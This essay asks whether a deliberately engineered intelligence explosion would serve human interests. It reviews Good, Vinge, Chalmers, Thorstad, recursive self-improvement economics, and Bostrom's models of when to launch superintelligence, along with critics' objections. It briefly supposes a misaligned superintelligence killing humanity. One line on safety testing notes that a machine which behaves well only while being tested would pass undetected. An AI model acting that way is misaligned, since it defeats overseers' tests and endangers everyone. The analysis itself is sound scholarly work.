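# Would an Engineered Technological Singularity Serve Human Interests?

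## What is an engineered singularity, and what would it mean for it to serve human interests?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines become more intelligent than people and progress passes largely out of human control. The best-known account of how this might happen is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly as each generation of systems builds a more capable one. An engineered singularity is an intelligence explosion that people deliberately start by designing machines that can design better machines. If it ran its course, it would end in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and whether it would be good for humans, and the second disagreement is partly about what the words mean.

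The core idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine will be better at it than people are. Its successors will design better machines still, and human intelligence will fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already written that an explosion in machine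 intelligence could bring a utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### Three meanings of one word

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped spread it with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), though they meant somewhat different things by it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who places Kurzweil, Vinge and Good in different schools of thought.

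Kurzweil is associated with accelerating change, the claim that technological progress as a whole keeps getting faster. This claim doesn't require a machine that designs machines. Vinge is associated with an event horizon, a limit on what people can foresee. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because our models of what happens next would no longer be useful once minds greater than ours were making the decisions. Good is associated with the intelligence explosion, a claim about a mechanism.

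These can occur separately. Technology could accelerate for a long time with humans still doing the inventing. An intelligence explosion could also be partly predictable. Chalmers points out that if people build machines that value scientific progress, and those machines build successors that value it too, we can reasonably expect a good deal of scientific progress. If Vinge's wall were completely opaque, nobody could say in advance whether a singularity would be good for humans. Vinge partly accepts this, and ends by suggesting that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

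The term also has a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of design work, and machines then take over that work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete within four years. Infinite speed is presumably physically impossible. Chalmers uses Good's sense instead, since a process that stopped at the physical limits could still produce machines far more capable than humans.

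### What "engineered" adds

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. Chalmers adds brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. In an engineered singularity, people deliberately pursue the first of Vinge's routes.

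Whether intelligence can keep increasing depends partly on the method used to create it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because, as he observes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same defect, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, but as long as they keep a biological core, its speed and perhaps its architecture will limit them, and Chalmers expects them to be a first stage at best. Machine learning looks more promising, because people who have a learning algorithm that produces a human-level system can go on to improve the algorithm or extend the training.

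The route also affects what the resulting minds want. An emulated or enhanced human is likely to start out with the basic values of the person it came from. A designed machine inherits no values, so its makers have to instill them some other way. Vinge wasn't sure that this counted against designed machines. Humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage about competition, and he thought a creature made from scratch might turn out more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". One of his early readers had remarked that amplifying a few individuals would create a rather sinister elite.

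A singularity could also arrive by drift, without anyone choosing it. Vinge thought that the worldwide Internet might bring one about first, and that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved, who had only been adjusting some parameters. He also thought that economic, military and even artistic competition would defeat any law against it. If he is right, nobody chooses a singularity, and it is a little odd to ask whether somebody should. People do choose an engineered singularity, so one can ask whose interests they had in mind. The distinction is not sharp, because a laboratory can intend every step of automating its own research without intending any particular outcome. "Engineered" describes how the process starts, and leaves open whether anyone steers it afterwards. Vinge compares the start to setting off an avalanche, where people are free to choose the first nudge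 but may not know which nudge is right.

### From AI to superintelligence

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences. Chalmers spells it out so that a critic has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he pictures as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

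1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are cautious by the standards of the field; Good, for example, expected his machine before 2000.

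For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people can in principle emulate it. He also argues that blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, so deliberate effort should produce it faster. The second step rests on extendible methods. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not need the machines to be conscious. This keeps the argument simple, but it leaves open whether any machine in a world full of superintelligence would have a life that goes well or badly.

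The argument depends most on its third step, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than they were at the start. In that case there is no intelligence explosion, even though machines keep building better machines forever.

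Chalmers replies that his argument survives even if there is no single thing called intelligence to multiply in this way. It needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. His examples of H include doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. He thinks the link to G is more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that skill in design might at least go along with skill in creating happy systems, though those systems would not necessarily be us.

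This gives Chalmers three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the top of the scale, or might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the returns might diminish as in the second series above. A correlation obstacle would let G explode without much effect on anything people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which can be situational (disasters, shortages of energy or money) or motivational (people or the machines decide against it). Chalmers regards diminishing returns as the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks a failure of motivation is more likely to stop the process than any structural obstacle. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point about this, they generally agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would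 then get there first.

### Would the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the notion of general intelligence and the possibility that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, as a singularity requires. Many things grow at an accelerating rate for a while and then stop. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and arrived at an infinite number of people in 2026.

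Thorstad first argues that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence. He then argues that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the ones in the shallows are gone. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because firms devoted far more money and people to the work. He thinks that using machines as researchers won't help, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. He also argues that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits on energy and transistor size are, in his view, a further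 constraint on growth. Lastly, he cites evidence from chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by remarking that a fairly small gap between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

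That seems right about the Turing example, but how much it weakens the thesis depends on what the thesis is meant to support. Thorstad's main target is growth that accelerates even in percentage terms, and Chalmers's argument doesn't require growth that fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He thinks this is too slow for an explosion, but it fits Chalmers's "within decades". Chalmers also needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Diminishing returns, however, would weaken even this more modest version of the argument.

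Economists have since put the issue in a form that one can at least try to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, C the capability of the systems that run them, and Ȧ the rate at which researchers (human or machine) improve A. Holding human labour and computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if

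$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term covers the way past discoveries help or hinder new ones, and in Thorstad's fishing pond it is well below one. The second covers the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. If the sum of the two terms is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is less, growth fizzles out. Good was therefore wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines, because it follows only if the sum is large enough, and the sum can fall back below one after a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities might grow rapidly without broad ones keeping up, which is Chalmers's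 correlation obstacle again.

The same framework helps with Thorstad's point about linear improvement. Chalmers had noticed that an argument of this kind can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and that is roughly what happens here. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of how capable AI models are, rise by roughly equal steps each time training compute multiplies by a given factor, which looks like the linear improvement Thorstad describes. When Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the index, the same data show capability growing as the 6.5th power of compute. Neither result settles Thorstad's point, because what matters is how much a better system speeds up research, and the strength of that feedback loop is the same on either scale.

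The evidence on that point in late 2026, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, comes largely from the AI companies themselves. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that its model Claude made them roughly four times as productive. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and in April 2026 an Anthropic model beat human researchers at making research decisions 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the company's models of the year before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies are reporting on their own products, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they use it to be generous. On their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the capabilities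 index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 divided by 6.5). The fourfold gain accompanied a rise of sixteen points, or about 9 per cent a point; meeting the threshold would have required a gain of roughly tenfold. So the loop does not yet appear to sustain itself, although they believe that the return per point has been rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. The crossing might be hard to detect, since *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) added that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, since compute, energy, data and human decisions may all limit it.

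Chalmers expected human decisions to matter most. There is some sign of such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least twenty American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026, but this falls far short of a decision not to build superintelligence.

### Interests of whom, and by what measure?

If nothing stops a singularity from happening, whether it serves human interests depends on what makes a life go well, whose lives count, and the standpoint we judge from.

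Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, whether or not this feels like anything. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them. The theories mostly agree about ordinary cases, such as a cure for cancer, but they disagree about some of the things a superintelligence could do. A machine that could supply pleasure directly would satisfy the hedonist. A desire theorist has to worry that changing what people want could be easier for a machine than providing it. And Chalmers mentions the possibility that certain intellectual endeavours would come to seem pointless, which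 an objective-list theorist might count as a real loss even for people who were enjoying themselves.

Whether a singularity serves human interests also depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are judged by how they affect people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might ever exist counts, including people whose existence depends on what we choose. The two views differ enormously if the future is long, since the people now alive would be a tiny fraction of those who might live. A third possibility is to consider the interests of the species. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. That is a claim about the species, which might survive with all its members miserable or end without any individual being worse off.

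Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of value. Agent-relative value is how good a world would be from somebody's point of view, for them and for those they care about. It includes prudential interest, which is what is good for a particular person. Agent-neutral value is how good it is that such a world exists, apart from any particular point of view. Chalmers gives the example of nonhuman systems replacing humans entirely. He thinks this would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. The distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral value is independent of the previous one. Somebody who gives equal weight to every living person, and none to merely possible people, holds a person-affecting view from a neutral standpoint.

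In one possible future, superintelligent machines cure every disease and look after everyone alive. People live for centuries in good health and pleasant company, with nothing they need to do. They gradually lose interest in having children. The last person dies contented, and the machines continue doing science that no human could have understood.

A hedonist who counts only people alive at the start should be delighted with the outcome. A desire theorist will hesitate, because many of those people wanted descendants, or wanted their language or religion to continue, and it isn't clear that losing these desires makes up for their frustration. Anyone who cares about the species must call the outcome a disaster. On an impersonal view, it is a vast loss of possible human lives, unless the machines are conscious and their lives go well enough to compensate. Someone who judges neutrally and ties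 value to intelligence and complexity might rank it among the best events in history. All these people could agree on the facts. It does seem strained to use the last view to argue that the singularity served *human* interests, rather than that it was good. But that objection is about what "human interests" means, and people who are convinced that the outcome was good may not much care whether the term applies.

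Definitions, numbered premises and invented cases like this one are the standard tools of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. "Continental philosophy" is a loose and disputed name for traditions descending from Hegel, Nietzsche, Husserl and Heidegger. Philosophers in these traditions study concepts through history, experience and society, and are more likely to ask how people came to see "human interests" as something a machine could serve.

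## What could people alive today gain or lose?

Superintelligence could benefit people alive today mainly by improving their health. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects it to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so that an Alzheimer's patient could regrow lost neurons and an old person could have a young body. People would also be much richer, and safer from other dangers, since a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. These gains depend on the superintelligence doing what people want, and the main risk if it doesn't is that it kills everyone.

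Some people think a risk of this kind is reason enough not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and other writers have compared building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will follow within a few decades. A Russian roulette player is safe until he picks up the gun, so Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, but the small daily risk of death adds up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but success brings years of better health. Whether to go ahead depends on the odds, on how much the patient values those later years, and on whether a more skilful surgeon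 will be available next year.

The rest of his paper quantifies this comparison from a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. It sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds.

### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If they launch it and survive, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than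 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent.

The general version also allows life to get better as well as longer:

$$x<1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁. The formula gives the condition under which launching is worth more.

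The threshold depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 they have left, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If it made life twice as good without lengthening it, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The 97 per cent figure depends on the assumption that people would have 1,400 years left, thirty-five times as long as the life they would be risking, and is only as credible as that assumption.

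The model also assigns a failed launch a value of zero, which could be too low or too high. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But some failures might be worse than death, such as a few people using the machines to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Giving those outcomes a negative value would lower the risk that people could accept.

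Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats two bargains as equal. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, yet it is hard to see why the first is better, since it will probably leave no human beings. The more elaborate models likewise treat a 20 per cent risk remaining at the best launch date as equivalent to killing a randomly chosen fifth of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

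Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He adds that killing part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match, and that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The point about life expectancy is fair. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because people who launch a machine knowing that it will probably kill everyone are not just letting something happen. An egalitarian has some reason to prefer the gamble in which everyone shares the same fate, though this is a strange kind of equality if everyone dies. At the least, the comparison suggests that life expectancy is a poor guide to the risks people may impose on one another.

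### When does waiting stop paying?

A patient can postpone an operation until the surgeon has had more practice. In Bostrom's second model, safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe while people go on dying at the usual rate. Suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and falls exponentially at rate k. If the launch takes place after t years, people can expect to live for

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

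more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find out when delay stops paying, compare the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. The risk falls at the rate kp, and each reduction is worth a share of 1,400 years, so people gain kp/m₁ years of expected life per year of delay. They also live through the delay, which adds one year per year. But a fraction m₀ of them die each year, and each of these loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have offered. The gains and losses balance when 1 + kp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁, and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

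$$p^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the same answer. It also agrees with the formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's appendix, where he writes r instead of k:

$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

People should launch when the falling risk reaches the threshold. If the risk starts below the threshold, they should launch at once.

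If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, k is about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243 divided by 0.1304, or 18.6 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.4 years to fall that far. At that point, another year of delay adds about 27.5 years of expected life by lowering the risk, plus the one year lived, and removes about 28.5 through deaths. Launching then gives people about 910 years on average, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, but a fifth of those alive at the start will have died waiting.

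If safety never improves, the threshold is 97 per cent, as in the first model. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent, so people who face a 50 per cent risk should launch immediately. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4 per cent, which takes less than four years. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. The slow case is uncomfortable because, on this model, the less progress researchers make in learning to control the machine, the sooner they should turn it on.

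The waits also depend on an approximation that makes delay look more dangerous than it is. The model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which means about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the population. The constant rate gives the right average life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the early years, since most people now alive will die several decades from now. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, but it makes the first years of a delay look about three times as deadly as they would be. If the rate is 0.8 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, the threshold in the example falls to about 6 per cent and the wait grows to about twenty years. The right answer is somewhere between the two results, because the death rate among people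 now alive will rise as they get older.

### What moves the date

Bostrom then adds discounting, better lives and risk aversion to the model. The table below uses the same example, a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The waits in every row but the first come from the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| What the model includes | Best wait | Risk at launch | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never |
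|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| The same discount, with later life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| The same discount, with later life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% | 94% |
| The same discount, later life twice as good, and risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. The usual reason for it, that one may not live that long, doesn't apply here because the model already accounts for deaths. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years people have now count as about 18. This lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 to 44 per cent, so the higher figure applies only to people who value distant years as much as near ones.

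Discounting pushes the launch later when only the length of life matters. It can bring the launch forward when life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for that improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent but only 5.7 years at 5 per cent. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait at a 3 per cent discount rate would still be about three and a half years in this example, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy what follows.

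Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them immediately. He models this risk aversion by counting each extra year for less than the one before. With a figure he takes from health economics research, a life ten times as long is about five and a half times as valuable. This attitude is still quite bold, since someone who had it would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. The research concerned ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would feel the same way about centuries.

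Safety testing lets developers base the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is when it first becomes available. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and developers test the machine each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The machine's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, it then becomes about 24 per cent after a pass or 64 per cent after a failure, so developers launch earlier if the machine keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This helps only if they are willing to act on a bad result and dangerous machines fail as often as the model assumes. A machine that behaved well only during tests would fail less often.

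The launch date above suits an average person, but the best date varies with age, health and wealth. In this example, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept any risk below about 54 per cent. The initial risk is 50 per cent, so this person should launch at once. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has reason to wait, because m₁ is set to the risk of death that such a person already has. Over a ten-year wait, this person would have a less than 1 per cent chance of dying, and the risk of the launch would fall to about 17 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the interests of the old, the sick and the poor conflict with those of the young and comfortable.

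Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is worse off. This favors an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and, if they are ill or old, less time to wait for better odds. On what he calls the "full cup" view, about seventy years of life is enough and more adds little, so the young are worse off because they haven't yet had a full life. That would make the best date considerably later. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years look unattractive mainly because of the frailty and loneliness that now come with old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. Even now, in a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. The study covers only old people and single years, so it doesn't show whether anyone would want to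 live a thousand years.

### Fast, then slow

Bostrom expects safety to improve unevenly. Until a superintelligent machine is nearly ready, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once they have the machine, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns.

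The threshold formula explains why this leads to a short pause. While researchers are cutting the risk at a rate of 90 per cent a year, they should wait until it falls to about 1 per cent. If progress slows to 10 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 19 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year it is 69 per cent. The best time to launch is therefore often when the rapid progress ends, which takes between a few months and a few years in most of Bostrom's scenarios. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose how soon to reach the period of rapid progress, they should often hurry, because that is when a month of work adds the most safety.

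Bostrom thinks a pause could do harm if it comes earlier or if governments handle it badly. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, which would make progress dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he says that it's unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

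Competition is a serious difficulty for the slogan because it already gives developers strong reasons to be swift and makes it hard for them to be slow. If developers moved swiftly and then could not slow down, people would face a worse gamble than the one Bostrom recommends. He does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he mentions that American and Chinese developers might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

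### Who consents to the operation?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He notes that in some versions of the model people should launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk of doom, though only if safety never improves and nobody discounts the future. More fundamentally, he objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject as absurd even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He regards it as an unattractive kind of paternalism to expose everyone to such a risk on the grounds that they are confused about what is good for them.

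He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström finds excessive, but he thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient who chooses a bypass risks only their own life, while launching superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including healthy 20-year-olds who would do better to wait.

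The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out most of what people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, since they already don't understand how most technology works. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. In the surgery case, the patient makes the final decision but can still use an account of the trade-offs, and one can give that account without saying who ought to decide.

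That seems right as a defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a favourable result would entitle anyone to launch. Kulveit and Häggström both worry that readers will treat the paper as a case for speed and then, when challenged, say that it only explores one set of assumptions. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to do the same. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people may well quote the paper that way, and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to examine the parts one at a time.

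### People who do not exist yet

He leaves out here the future generations that extinction would prevent. Another critic in the same discussion pointed out that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, and that we probably wouldn't be here if they had. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had taken the impersonal view, and that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they valued everyone who might ever live equally. The critic accepted this, but replied that caring less about future people is different from not caring about them at all. Most politicians would presumably be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive could expect a happy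 life.

Even a little concern for future people makes the best launch date considerably later. In the example above, the best launch for existing people comes after 9.4 years, with a 19 per cent risk of extinction and an average of 910 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future people, they could still expect more than 800 years each and could wait almost twenty years to launch, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent.

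*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes the impersonal view and weighs the danger of launching against the other threats to civilisation that persist in the meantime. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving equals the yearly risk from those other threats. If they carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year (a number chosen only for illustration), and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year as before, this means waiting nearly forty years for the AI risk to fall from 50 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk, so better safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

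So the two views differ mainly on how much risk to take. Neither implies that people should never build superintelligence, and neither supports launching it at high risk if they can reduce that risk quickly.

### Could people have these things without superintelligence?

All these calculations compare superintelligence with medicine roughly as it is now, and Bostrom accepts that this matters. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching, because most people could expect to live that long anyway. Under the formula, doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years through ordinary medical progress would lower the threshold in the example from 19 to 10 per cent and lengthen the wait from about nine years to fifteen. If medical progress cut the yearly risk of death to m₁, the numerator would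 be zero, and no risk would be worth taking for the sake of longer life.

Even if mortality collapsed, impatience and the hope of a better life would remain reasons to launch. When Bostrom includes both and assumes rapid early progress in safety, such a collapse lengthens the best pause only modestly at a 3 per cent discount rate. At 1.5 per cent it lengthens the pause a good deal more, particularly if the initial risk is very high.

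Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. His main results in effect assume that the medical progress won't happen. Asked about this, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay, but said that progress had been slow, that new treatments might be expensive, and that civilisation could meet with some other disaster in the meantime. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medical research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. These points are sensible, but they don't give a probability. The probability doesn't have to be high to matter, because people can still launch next year if the treatments fail to arrive, but they can't undo a launch.

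The promised benefits also differ in how much intelligence they require. A system that predicts which molecules will kill a tumour doesn't have to design its own successor, so curing particular diseases may not require an intelligence explosion. Reversing ageing throughout the body is a harder case, because it may involve many interacting processes that no specialised system can handle. But even a superintelligence would have to test whether its treatments worked in people. Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to delay the medical benefits of AI systems just below superintelligence, but in his models mortality falls on the day a superintelligence is launched.

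Much of the abundance does not require superintelligence either. A poor person's quality of life could double with the clean water, medicines and income that people in rich countries already have. Superintelligence might produce these things faster, but whether they would reach the people who lack them depends on who controls it.

Protection from other dangers may be the hardest benefit to get from narrower AI systems, partly because those systems add to the dangers. Bostrom worries that specialised AI could help people make new bioweapons or run vast swarms of drones, and that its spread could set off a major war. A world that stopped short of superintelligence would have to manage these threats with human institutions, and he thinks more advanced AI could help. Yudkowsky and Soares, who seem to want superintelligence eventually, would first have a team of genetically engineered geniuses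 work out how to build it safely. That would take a very long time, and most people alive today would not live to benefit.

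## Would a superintelligent machine want what is good for humans?

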